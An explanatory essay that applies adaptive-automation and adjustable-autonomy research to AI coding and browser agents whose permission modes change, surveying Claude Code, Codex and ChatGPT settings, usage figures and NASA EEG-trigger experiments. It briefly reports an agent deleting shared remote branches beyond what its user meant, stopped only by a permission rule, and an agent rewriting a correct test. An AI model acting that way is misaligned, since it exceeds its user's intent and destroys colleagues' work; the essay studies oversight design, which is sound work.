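# Adaptive and adjustable automation research as a guide to AI agents whose autonomy changes during a task

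## What it means for an agent's autonomy to change during a task

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by reading files, running commands, booking appointments or sending messages. It takes some actions on its own and others only with a person's consent, and which actions need consent can change during the task. Psychologists and engineers have studied machines whose autonomy changes in this way since the 1970s, mainly in cockpits and process plants, under the name adaptive automation. Around 2000, computer scientists began studying a related problem, which they called adjustable autonomy. Much of what both groups found concerns choices that the designer or user of an AI agent now faces, although the people they studied worked under rather different conditions.

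### One session at several levels

The autonomy of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, changes during ordinary use. Suppose a developer wants it to rewrite the login code of a web application. This example is invented but follows the behaviour Anthropic describes in the product's documentation. She begins in plan mode, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a proposal, but cannot edit the source code. She changes two points in the proposal and approves it. Her approval switches the session to another permission mode (a setting that determines which kinds of action the agent may take without approval). The agent now creates and edits files in the project folder without asking, and she turns to her email.

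Twenty minutes later she tells the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of changes to the code. Some branches exist only on her machine, while remote branches sit on a server she shares with her colleagues. The agent lists the remote branches, picks out those whose names fit a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. Her setting covers file edits but not this command, so the program stops and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. She refuses because she meant the branches on her own machine. Later she sees the agent rewriting a test that was already correct. She stops it, explains the mistake and lets it continue.

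The branch episode is based on a real incident, one of several in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that were adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user gave this same instruction, and the agent listed the remote branches, built the pattern and issued the delete. The default rules, as reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, put deleting remote branches in the same class as overwriting a project's shared history. The interruption is also of a common kind. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections.

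| Step | What the agent may do without asking | What caused the change | Who started it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Read and explore | The start of the task | The developer |
| Editing | Change files in the project | Her approval of the plan | The developer |
| Deleting remote branches | Nothing until she answers | A command outside her setting | The program |
| Correction | Nothing until she has explained | Her noticing a wrong edit | The developer |

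The permission mode stayed the same when the deletion came up. One setting let the agent work with files on its own but required the developer's approval for actions on the shared server, so the agent's autonomy varied from action to action while the status bar did not change. For the developer, the effect was the same as a change of mode, because she now had to make a decision after the agent had been deciding for itself.

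The prompt also took her away from her email, and to answer it well she had to work out what the agent had been doing, which branches the pattern matched and who else was using them. If she had been at lunch, the agent would have sat idle until she came back. Another design might have waited ten minutes and then cancelled the deletion, or asked a colleague.

### The terms

The level of automation changes during such a session. This level is how much of a task the machine does and how much it may do without asking. An agent that edits files freely works at a higher level than one that may only propose edits. A trigger is the condition that causes the level to change, and in this case it is a command outside the permitted kind.

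The two main terms in the human-factors literature, adaptive and adaptable automation, differ in who changes the level of automation. In adaptive automation, the machine changes it in response to a measured condition. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the person's place, and after it has blocked three in a row or twenty in total, the program goes back to prompting the person. In adaptable automation, the person changes the level, as the developer did when she approved the plan. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, a NASA review, uses "adaptive" more broadly, for automation in which pilot and system share control over the changes. The narrower definition is worth keeping because a person using adaptable automation has to notice that a change is due and find a moment to make it, whereas with adaptive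 automation she has to notice that one has happened.

In multi-agent research, adjustable autonomy means that agents vary their own autonomy by passing decisions to people or other agents and taking them back. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that might move a routine appointment by itself but should not cancel an important meeting without permission. A handover is any transfer of control over a task or decision between agent and person, in either direction. The approval prompt handed the decision about the branches to the developer, and her refusal handed the work back to the agent. The transition cost of a handover is the time, errors and effort it causes.

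Human-factors researchers call the person working with an automated system the "operator." "Supervisor" is a better word for the person responsible for an AI agent while it works, usually its user, because that person may not be operating anything.

Mental workload is the share of a person's attention and thinking that the work takes up at a given moment. Automation does not always lower it. Prinzel describes a co-pilot who must reprogram the flight computer during descent, when he should be looking out for other aircraft. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The developer has situation awareness if she knows that the command would delete branches on the shared server, that two colleagues are still working in them, and that they would find their work gone in the morning.

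The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of this awareness, and of skill, that leaves a person slow or unable to take over from automation. The standard example is a pilot who has watched an autopilot for hours and must suddenly fly by hand. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, the psychologist Christopher Wickens cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 as a case where people had to step in when automation failed. He traces the loss of awareness to two causes. One is complacency, in which people rely on the automation too much and stop looking. The other is the generation effect, in which people remember actions less well when they did not produce them themselves. Wickens does not treat the loss as inevitable. He and four colleagues reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and did not necessarily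 worsen the response to failures. He sees hints that whether it does depends on good displays and training.

### Where the research came from

After the Second World War, designers who divided work between people and machines tended to keep the division fixed. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts published the best-known guide, a list of what people and machines each do better. In the 1970s, the engineer William Rouse asked whether the division could instead change from moment to moment. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes an arrangement that Rouse and a colleague tested in 1979. The computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was steering. The trigger was the number of waiting tasks, which a computer can count. Rouse's group also insisted that the person must know which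 tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, the pair would have the same problems as a human team whose members are unsure who is responsible for what.

In 1988 Rouse added the argument, quoted by Prinzel, that the machine will probably have to start a change because the person who needs help is by definition too busy to arrange it. This is the basic case for adaptive over adaptable automation, and at that point it rested mostly on reasoning.

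Experiments followed in the 1990s, when a US Navy programme on "intelligent cockpits" paid for much of the work of Raja Parasuraman, Mark Scerbo and others in aviation psychology. Looking back in 2013 for Hancock and colleagues' history, Parasuraman says that adaptive automation had been shown to reduce "at least partly" some problems of automation, including uneven workload, complacency and lost situation awareness. He listed as still open whether changes are better made by the system or by the user, and what should trigger them. Researchers had already tried many triggers, including signals from the operator's brain and heart. Some of the vocabulary for the dispute over who should make changes came from outside aviation. In 1994 Reinhard Oppermann, who worked on software that adjusts to its users, distinguished adaptive from adaptable systems.

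Multi-agent researchers came to the subject through software assistants that acted for people in an office, such as those of the Electric Elves project around 2000. These people were often unavailable, so an assistant needed a way to decide whether to act, ask, wait or pass the decision on, given that an answer might come late or not at all. Mirsky and colleagues list these as established problems of adjustable autonomy that have recurred with language-model agents.

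### Bainbridge's ironies

While Rouse was working out how a computer might relieve a busy operator, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to an operator when the computer does nearly everything. Her five-page paper deals mostly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She reports no experiment of her own and argues from other people's studies and from what happens in control rooms, so the paper is better evidence that a difficulty exists than of how large it is.

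She observes that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator must usually watch the automation and take over when it fails, but has become worse at both because the machine does the work. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice. The operator also takes over when something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than normal operation.

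The operator also needs to know the plant's current state, which takes time to learn. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once when the automation fails has no time to do this, so he decides with minimal information.

People also struggle to monitor automation. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log did little good, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More seriously, if a computer got the job because it weighs more factors, faster,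 than a person can, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them, only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people to do so.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The developer at her approval prompt is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator. She must make decisions about work she neither did nor followed, and the generation effect gives a reason to think she will remember the agent's steps less well than her own. This applies whether the machine is an autopilot or a language model, so it is fair to expect the out-of-the-loop problem among supervisors of agents. Its size is much harder to predict, because several of the conditions behind the older findings have changed.

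One difference between the aviation work and coding agents is who does the task by default. In the aviation work, as Prinzel describes it, the pilot flies by hand and automation comes in only when the task demands more than the pilot can manage. A coding agent does most of the work itself, and a person comes in when an action looks dangerous. A pilot who gets a task back may have been doing it ten minutes earlier, whereas a developer may never have touched the files in question, so results on how well pilots resume control could easily overestimate how well a developer would take over.

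Another difference is that an agent's supervisor may be away or asleep, whereas a plant operator, even a bored one, is in the room and an alarm will reach him. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three sets of changes to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents letting users leave as a purpose of the product, since they cannot start a large task and walk away if they must approve every file write and command.

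It is unclear how common this is. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, the agent's median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one stretch in a thousand ran beyond 45 minutes. A developer has probably not left during a 45-second stretch. But the data predate the company's decision to make auto mode the default starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, and they measure only how long the agent worked, not whether anyone was watching. Users also chose their own level of autonomy, rather than being assigned one as operators are in experiments, so the data cannot show how a level affects the person supervising.

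An agent's advantage is that it can often stop. Bainbridge advised shutting down a failing process automatically wherever shutdown is simple and cheap, and she saw the hard cases in processes that cannot stop, such as an aircraft in the air. Most coding work is easy to stop. An agent that waits at a prompt does no damage, and the developer can take the half hour that the plant operator never got, though nothing compels her to use it. But an agent that halts midway through moving a company's database to a new format may leave it in a worse condition than if it had finished or never started, so Mirsky and colleagues want an agent's decision to allow for slow answers and for actions already under way.

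They also caution that the guarantees of multi-agent methods, which hold within a formal model of the task, may fail when the agent misreads language, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. The branch incident is an example, because the agent took "old branches" to include those on the server and went ahead without asking. An agent can calculate whether a question is worth the interruption only if it recognises that there is something to ask. A rule in the surrounding program saved the developer's branches, and it would have stopped the command however sure the agent was of its reading.

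## Choosing the levels an agent can work at

The rule that stopped the branch deletion applied because of the developer's permission mode. If she had started the session in the mode that skips approvals, the command would have run immediately. Permission modes are a form of adaptable automation, but the vendor decides which levels users can choose and which is the default. Products differ a good deal on both. Most of the evidence on how people use these settings comes from one company's counts of its own users.

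### Claude Code's six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for this setting, lists six modes. The table gives them as they stood in November 2026.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions | How to enter it mid-session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | The user gets a prompt | Shift+Tab |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user gets a prompt | Shift+Tab |
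| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the user approves a plan | Shift+Tab or a typed command |
| Auto | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever the classifier passes | The program blocks them, and goes back to prompting after repeated blocks | Shift+Tab |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions approved beforehand | The program refuses them | Not possible; set at launch |
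| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few actions still cause a prompt or a refusal | Shift+Tab, if enabled at launch |

In Manual mode the agent needs approval for most edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network access. Accept edits mode suits people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve them one at a time. Despite its name, it also lets the agent run commands that move and delete files in the project folder without approval. When the user approves a plan, she also chooses the next level, such as auto mode or approving each edit herself.

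"Don't ask" mode and bypass mode both spare the user almost all prompts. "Don't ask" mode refuses any action that would have caused a prompt, while bypass mode runs it. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside a container or a similar isolated environment, where the agent cannot damage the rest of the machine.

The six modes are therefore hard to place on one scale from low to high autonomy. A mode determines which actions need consent and what happens when nobody has given it. Don't ask mode permits little and never waits for a person. Manual mode also permits little but waits every time, so it is no use for an unattended overnight test run.

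In the terminal, the user switches modes by pressing Shift+Tab, which cycles from auto to Manual, accept edits, plan and back to auto. A status bar shows the current mode. The editor, desktop and web versions have a menu instead. Asking the agent in chat to change its mode has no effect. If the user enabled bypass mode at launch, it comes just before auto in the cycle, so she passes through it to reach auto. While the agent is still planning, Shift+Tab leaves plan mode, but once the finished plan is on the screen, Shift+Tab approves it. A user who wants to leave without approving the plan must press Escape first, or Shift+Tab will set the agent to work.

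She can also change the mode from an approval prompt. In Claude Code's Manual and accept edits modes, the prompt for a shell command includes an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. This saves her a step, but it means she decides about the whole session while thinking about a single command.

### Separate settings for reach and approval

Two settings determine the level of autonomy in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent's commands can do, and an approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so a command that tries to write outside it fails even if the agent has judged it safe. The user can make the sandbox read-only, let the agent write in the current workspace, or remove the limits. Under the usual approval policy,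 Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, but there is also a policy under which it never asks.

With workspace writing and no approvals, the agent can edit and test code without prompting the user, but it cannot change files outside the workspace or, by default, reach the network. Claude Code's bypass mode also removes the prompts but sets no such limits, so users have to add a sandbox or container themselves. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent guide to the tool, reports that OpenAI has removed a launch option called "full-auto", which combined workspace writing with no approvals. Users now have to name the two settings separately, and automated jobs that still use the old option fail. The change is inconvenient for users, but the old name implied more freedom than the option gave.

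A third setting determines who answers the requests. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions", in its Chinese edition), users of the ChatGPT desktop app can choose "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" or "Full access". The first two have the same workspace boundary and differ only in whether the user or a reviewing model answers a request to cross it. A user who is tired of prompts can therefore hand the reviewing to the model without widening what the agent can reach.

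Someone who switches from one product to another cannot tell from the names of the levels how often the agent will ask for permission. Under "Ask for approval", for example, the agent edits files in the workspace and runs routine local commands without asking, which Claude Code's Manual mode does not allow.

### Agents that work in a browser

A sandbox around a project folder does little for an agent that works on websites, because its actions take effect on other people's servers. These agents tend to set permissions by site or app. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for a browser agent: approving each action, having actions reviewed automatically, and skipping approvals. When the agent asks for permission, the user can allow one action or all actions on that site. Even on an allowed site, the agent still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially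 sensitive information or grants an authorisation. It may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything, whatever the user has approved.

Such fixed limits make a high level of autonomy less dangerous, but the guide's account of them is not easy to follow. In its description of the skipping mode, the agent does not pause to ask, but elsewhere the guide lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, so a user could reasonably expect either behaviour.

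ChatGPT's built-in browser allows a fuller handover. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and the agent see the same page, and the agent can wait while she signs in with her password and then gives the browser back. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the user chooses which desktop apps ChatGPT may operate. Requests for access to these apps go straight to her, even when a reviewing model answers her other approval requests.

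### What people do with the settings

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

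The 62% counts everyone who did either thing at least once, so it includes both a developer who allowed one harmless command and one who never sees a prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, and a minority of heavy users could account for most of them. The product's design may also explain part of the 25%. A session can reach bypass mode only if the user enabled it at launch, so anyone who expects to want it has a reason to start in it.

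All of these figures show people raising the level. Anthropic published them in support of a new default and gave no matching count of how often people lower it. It does report that some customers lower it. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems, the ones customers depend on. He switches to accept edits mode and checks each call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, goes back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Anthropic chose whom to feature, so these cases show that people can use the modes this way, but not how many do.

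*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an independent study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, reports similar findings. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6% approved requests by default, while 22.4% refused blanket permission and wanted to be asked each time. In an isolated environment, 82.2% were more likely to grant permission, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, respondents described adjusting their care to the action and the setting, whereas a permission mode sets one baseline for a whole session. Allow-rules are one way to add that flexibility.

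### Permissions that outlast their task

An allow-rule stays in force after the task for which the person created it. Suppose the developer, tired of approving test runs, lets every command that begins with "python" run without her approval. She is thinking only of the tests, but a Python command can also delete files, read passwords or contact a server. A month later, during another task, the agent runs a Python script that empties a database table. No prompt appears, because the rule checks only how the command begins, not what the script does. The agent is now working at a higher level of autonomy than she chose for this task.

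Rules this broad are common. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and that another 43% have rules for interpreters, programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. It considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. As worded, the figures could be percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or of only the users who wrote rules, in which case about half did.

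In auto mode, Claude Code suspends these broad rules so that the commands still go to the classifier, and it restores them when the user leaves the mode. A developer who switches to Manual before delicate work, meaning to check everything herself, also restores her Python rule, so the agent's Python commands run without a prompt or a classifier check.

A restriction stated in conversation can be less durable than a permission. If the user tells the agent in auto mode not to push her code to the server, the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the ban. But the classifier rereads the ban from the conversation each time, so the ban may be lost when the program condenses a long conversation to save space. When the user needs a guarantee, Anthropic therefore advises adding a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode.

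How long a permission should last depends partly on how much it allows. When a user approves a blocked action by chat in auto mode, she must name the action and what makes it dangerous, and her approval covers one action unless she says it should keep applying. In VS Code, Claude Code starts a new conversation in the last mode the user picked if that was Manual, accept edits or auto, but plan and bypass last only for the conversation in which they were chosen. The Cowork side panel in Chrome keeps whichever mode the user switched to, so someone who skips approvals for one trusted task will start the next task without them too. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* recommends approving everything for one session rather than in every workspace, unless the user needs the wider permission.

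Expiry brings back the prompts that people wrote rules to avoid. A program could instead learn from what a person keeps approving, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Both Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT have a list of standing permissions that the user can revoke. The list helps only if she remembers to check it, and nothing in her ordinary work reminds her to, because a standing permission removes the prompt.

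### When the vendor changes the default

Anthropic described Claude Code's earlier default as requiring approval for every file write and shell command. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, partly because auto mode's classifier had blocked far more dangerous commands in a study than paid testers did. On 22 October it said that most Claude apps would follow a week later on the same plans. By late November, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, except at organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, where they still started in Manual.

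The vendor raised the autonomy level for users who had never changed the setting. In the terminal, Claude Code shows a notice once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode because of the new default. A user who misses it may think the lack of prompts means that the agent has done nothing risky.

People who had saved their own default keep it, though the program may ask them once whether they want to switch. An option given at launch also overrides the default. The change therefore mainly affects people who had expressed no preference, and it gives their agents more autonomy. A habitual user of bypass mode who accepts the one-time offer gives the agent less autonomy, because in auto mode a classifier checks actions that previously ran unchecked. Whether agents as a whole gained autonomy depends on how many people are in each group.

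The August figures are only a rough guide to how many users leave such settings alone. About 38% had neither used bypass mode nor clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, but that was mostly under a default that kept interrupting them. Auto mode gives users fewer occasions to reconsider. Every prompt in Manual mode reminds users that they can change the setting, and many prompts now include a button for doing so. In auto mode the main reminder is a blocked action, which occurred in roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto. A default that is too high will therefore probably go uncorrected for longer than one that is too low.

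OpenAI has kept a more cautious starting point and recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. The other two modes do not appear in the desktop app's menu until the user enables them in the settings. Enabling a mode does not select it or change existing chats, so a user raising the level for the first time must enable the new mode and then select it.

### Dividing the levels and showing them

A designer can keep the number of modes small and let the level vary by tool, account or place. OpenAI lists up to four levels for ChatGPT's connections to other apps: always asking, allowing reads, allowing low-risk actions and allowing everything. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains how to set a level for each connected account, so a user could let the agent read her private calendar freely but have it ask before reading her employer's. Codex recommends letting the agent write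 in folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. For other folders it recommends read-only access, presumably because mistakes there would be harder to undo.

This fits how Salerno and colleagues' respondents describe their caution, but every division adds a decision, and it is not clear that people are good at making such decisions in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approving each action, having a model review each action, and writing rules beforehand about which consequences to allow. The participants' rules blocked less overreach (actions beyond the agent's authority) than either alternative. When participants could decide something beforehand, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Finer settings may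 therefore lead to the same prompts they were meant to replace.

People also need to see which level is in force, as Rouse's group insisted. Claude Code's status bar shows the mode but not the standing rules that modify it, so "Manual mode on" looks the same whether or not a Python rule is in force. Plan mode has a similar gap. In a terminal session with bypass mode available, the program does not enforce plan mode's ban on edits, so an edit that the agent attempts while planning runs.

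The display can also be wrong for someone supervising from elsewhere. A user can follow a session on her computer from her phone, where a menu shows the current mode. But as Anthropic explains, the session never reports bypass mode to the phone app. If she switches to bypass at her desk and then goes out, her phone still shows the earlier, more cautious mode, and the lack of prompts looks as if the agent has done nothing that needs her approval.

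## Using the person's workload or physiology as the trigger

The permission settings of Claude Code and Codex don't adjust to how busy the person is. A prompt appears whether the developer is idle, in a meeting or drowsy. In much of the research on adaptive automation, by contrast, researchers monitored the operator and had the machine take over work when she had too much to do and hand some back when she had too little. Their measurements ranged from counting errors to recording brain activity. This approach worked in several experiments, at least on the simple tasks that the participants performed.

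### The kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What the machine has to measure | When it can react |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The aircraft, the plant or its surroundings | As the event happens, or earlier if it follows a schedule |
| Operator performance | Errors, response times, missed signals | After the operator has begun to do worse |
| Physiology | Signals from the brain, heart or eyes | Within seconds, depending on how long the machine averages the signal |
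| Model of the operator | Her current tasks, and an estimate of how many she can handle | Before the overload, if the model is right |
| Combination | Two or more of these | When the slowest required signal arrives |

A critical event is the easiest trigger to build because it requires no information about the person. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, give the example of an aircraft that starts its defensive measures when it detects antiaircraft radar. The designer has to assume that the event overloads the operator, but some operators will be comfortable during it, and others will be overloaded when no such event occurs.

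A performance trigger does measure the person. Prinzel mentions a 2002 system that monitored how well air traffic controllers did on a secondary task and used the results to decide when to help them process information. The psychologist Mark Scerbo objected that a performance trigger makes a system "entirely reactive", because the person has to do badly before it helps. A secondary task presumably gives earlier warning, because a busy person neglects it first. But *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) points out that people who supervise automation do very little that a machine could score. This applies to a developer watching an agent at least as much as to a pilot watching an autopilot.

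Physiological signals avoid the problem because the brain and heart produce them even when the hands are still. They can also detect changes in workload quickly. Prinzel and colleagues cite an experiment by Humphrey and Kramer in which 1 to 11 seconds of recorded brain responses were enough to tell light work from heavy with 90% accuracy. The participants had only two tasks, monitoring and mental arithmetic, and the researchers classified the recordings afterwards.

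A model of the operator needs no sensors. Under Rouse's 1979 rule, the computer took over decisions sooner if the operator was steering by hand. The rule is a small model because it assumes that an operator who is steering can handle fewer other tasks. A model can trigger automation before the operator is overloaded, but its predictions will be wrong for anyone who is faster, slower or more tired than it assumes.

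Designers can also combine triggers. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, describes systems that switch only when performance drops and a workload measure is high. Requiring both signals should prevent some false alarms, but the system can't react until the slower one appears.

### A loop that runs through the operator's brain

The best-documented physiological trigger comes from NASA's Langley Research Center. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, built a closed loop, in which the operator's brain activity changes the task and the changed task then affects her brain activity. In the experiments that followed, the task was usually tracking, which means holding a drifting cursor in the middle of a screen with a joystick. The loop has four steps:

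1. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity. Software measures its power in three frequency bands: theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22).
2. The software combines the three into an engagement index, beta/(alpha + theta).
3. It updates the index every two seconds and checks whether it has risen or fallen. Later versions compare it with the person's own baseline.
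4. Depending on the answer, the computer either does the tracking itself or leaves it to the person, and the cycle starts again.

The formula is based on earlier findings that beta activity tends to rise with arousal and that low attention is associated with more theta activity. If beta power is 6, alpha 11 and theta 9, in arbitrary units, the index is 6/(11 + 9), or 0.30. If the person becomes more alert and the values change to 7, 10 and 8, the index rises to 7/(10 + 8), or about 0.39. Some of the studies multiply the index by 20, which changes only its scale.

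The rule in step 4 can run in two directions. Under negative feedback, the computer takes over the tracking when the index rises and gives it back when the index falls. Steering by hand should make the person more engaged, which raises the index until the computer takes over. She then only watches, so the index falls until she gets the joystick back. Control switches often between her and the computer, and her engagement stays near the middle.

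Positive feedback reverses the rule. She keeps steering when her engagement rises, which raises it further, and only watches when it falls, which lowers it further. The stretches in each mode should therefore become longer and more irregular.

Positive feedback is useful for testing the index, though nobody would want it in a cockpit. If an index picked up only electrical noise from the amplifier, giving the person the joystick would not affect it, and the task would switch about equally often under both rules. A clear difference between the two conditions therefore shows that the index responds to what the person is doing. Pope and colleagues tried seven definitions of the index, three of them as experimental controls, and beta/(alpha + theta) did best.

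An index could still pass this test for the wrong reason, for example by responding to hand movements on the joystick. Partly because of this uncertainty, Frederick Freeman, a psychologist who worked with the NASA group, later switched to a task that required almost no movement.

### What the experiments found

Pope's study had only six participants and reported only how the task switched, so it could not show whether the loop helped anyone. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated it with 36 students, 12 for each of three indices. The students worked through three 16-minute trials that alternated every four minutes between negative and positive feedback. With beta/(alpha + theta), the task switched more often under negative feedback in all three trials, as predicted. The other two indices, beta/alpha and 1/alpha, showed no consistent pattern.

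The students also tracked better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 against 12.03 under positive feedback, about 8% lower. Because of technical problems, these figures cover only the last 18 participants, and only the periods when someone was steering. Positive feedback was also expected to work badly, so the comparison doesn't show whether the loop works better than steering all the time or a sensible fixed division of work.

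The improvement in tracking did not depend significantly on which index controlled the switching, although only one index produced the expected switches. With six people per index, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. But the benefit might also have come from the pattern of switches, regardless of what triggered them.

Prinzel and colleagues tested whether timing the changes in automation to the person helps. Some of their 36 participants had their own EEG control the switches, while others received a copy of the switches that another person's EEG had produced, or a random sequence. Those whose own EEG was used had lower tracking error and reported less workload than the other participants. This is the best evidence from the NASA work that timing the changes to the person helps.

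The result did not carry over cleanly to monitoring. *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* (Freeman, 2000) tested 70 participants in seven groups, who watched pairs of lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and responded when the lines were slightly taller. For some participants, the EEG controlled how often the lines appeared. People under negative feedback detected a larger share of the targets as the session went on, while several other groups got worse. But people whose lines followed a copy of the negative-feedback group's schedule ended up doing about as well. Freeman concluded that the changing pace itself might have kept people alert, and that the experiment needed to be repeated. This less favourable result is more relevant to AI agents than the tracking result, because supervising an agent is more like watching for rare signals than like tracking.

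More realistic tasks have also given positive results. Wilson and Russell's *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007) reports that operators controlling simulated uninhabited aircraft performed significantly better when their physiological signals triggered help. A neural network used these signals to classify each operator's mental workload as high or low during the task. The experimenters set the difficult version of the task separately for each operator, because a load that overloads one person may be routine for another.

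Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) describe a 1997 experiment in which adaptive allocation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and made it worse in between. If that holds more widely, a workload trigger should leave the automation level unchanged for most of a shift.

Few of these systems have reached working control rooms. In 2012 Feigh and colleagues still described most adaptive systems as experimental rather than practical, and blamed the difficulty of sensing what the user needs. Work continues in fields such as air traffic control. In a 2026 paper on CODA, a digital assistant for controllers, Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues write that researchers are increasingly exploring adaptive automation in that field.

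### The average effect

Johnson pooled 35 studies published since 2000 in a meta-analysis and reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35, safety measures such as the detection of critical events by 0.30, and trust by 0.40. It reduced workload by about 0.50. If scores are normally distributed, a g of 0.35 means that about 64% of people with adaptive automation do better than the average person without it.

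Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state had the strongest effects, followed by those based on events, while those based on performance had the weakest and least consistent effects. This would favour using physiology as the trigger. She suggests that performance triggers are weak because people dislike a machine that takes over as soon as they make a mistake. In some of the earlier experiments she cites, performance triggers raised workload, fatigue and anxiety.

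These averages deserve little weight, however. The paper does not list the 35 studies or give separate effect sizes for each kind of trigger. It says it will report statistics on how much the studies disagreed, but does not. The three confidence intervals all extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a surprising coincidence for outcomes measured in different sets of studies. Johnson also counts systems in which the user changes the level as adaptive, so the averages mix two designs that most researchers in this field try to separate. The direction of the effects fits the individual experiments, but a designer should not rely on their reported size.

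### Noise, baselines and rapid switching

EEG signals are weak and easy to disturb. Feigh and colleagues write that experimenters glued older sensors to the head and wired them to a computer, and that the signals were hard to read accurately in noisy surroundings. Sensors have improved since, but the software still has to discard bad readings. In his vigilance study, Freeman threw out any short stretch of recording in which the voltage exceeded a preset limit by more than 25%.

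He also averaged the index over the last 20 seconds, which smooths out noise but delays the response; a longer window increases both effects. If a person's engagement suddenly drops by 0.8 standard deviations and the trigger is a drop of 0.4 in the average, the 20-second average reaches the trigger about ten seconds later, when low readings fill half the window.

The same reading can mean different things in different people. The first version of the loop avoided this problem by using only whether the index was rising or falling, but this caused a worse error. Suppose an operator's index is normally 8 but has fallen to 4 because she is drowsy. If it rises to 4.5, the computer registers rising engagement and takes the task away from her, just when she needs something to do. Prinzel and colleagues describe this flaw and its remedy, comparing the index with the person's own average from a period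 before the task. In a 1997 experiment, this version improved performance and regulated workload better than the earlier one had.

However, a baseline taken at nine in the morning may be a poor standard for the same person at five in the afternoon. Freeman's participants worked for 40 minutes after a ten-minute practice session, but he had pointed out in 1995 that hours or days of use might change the effects.

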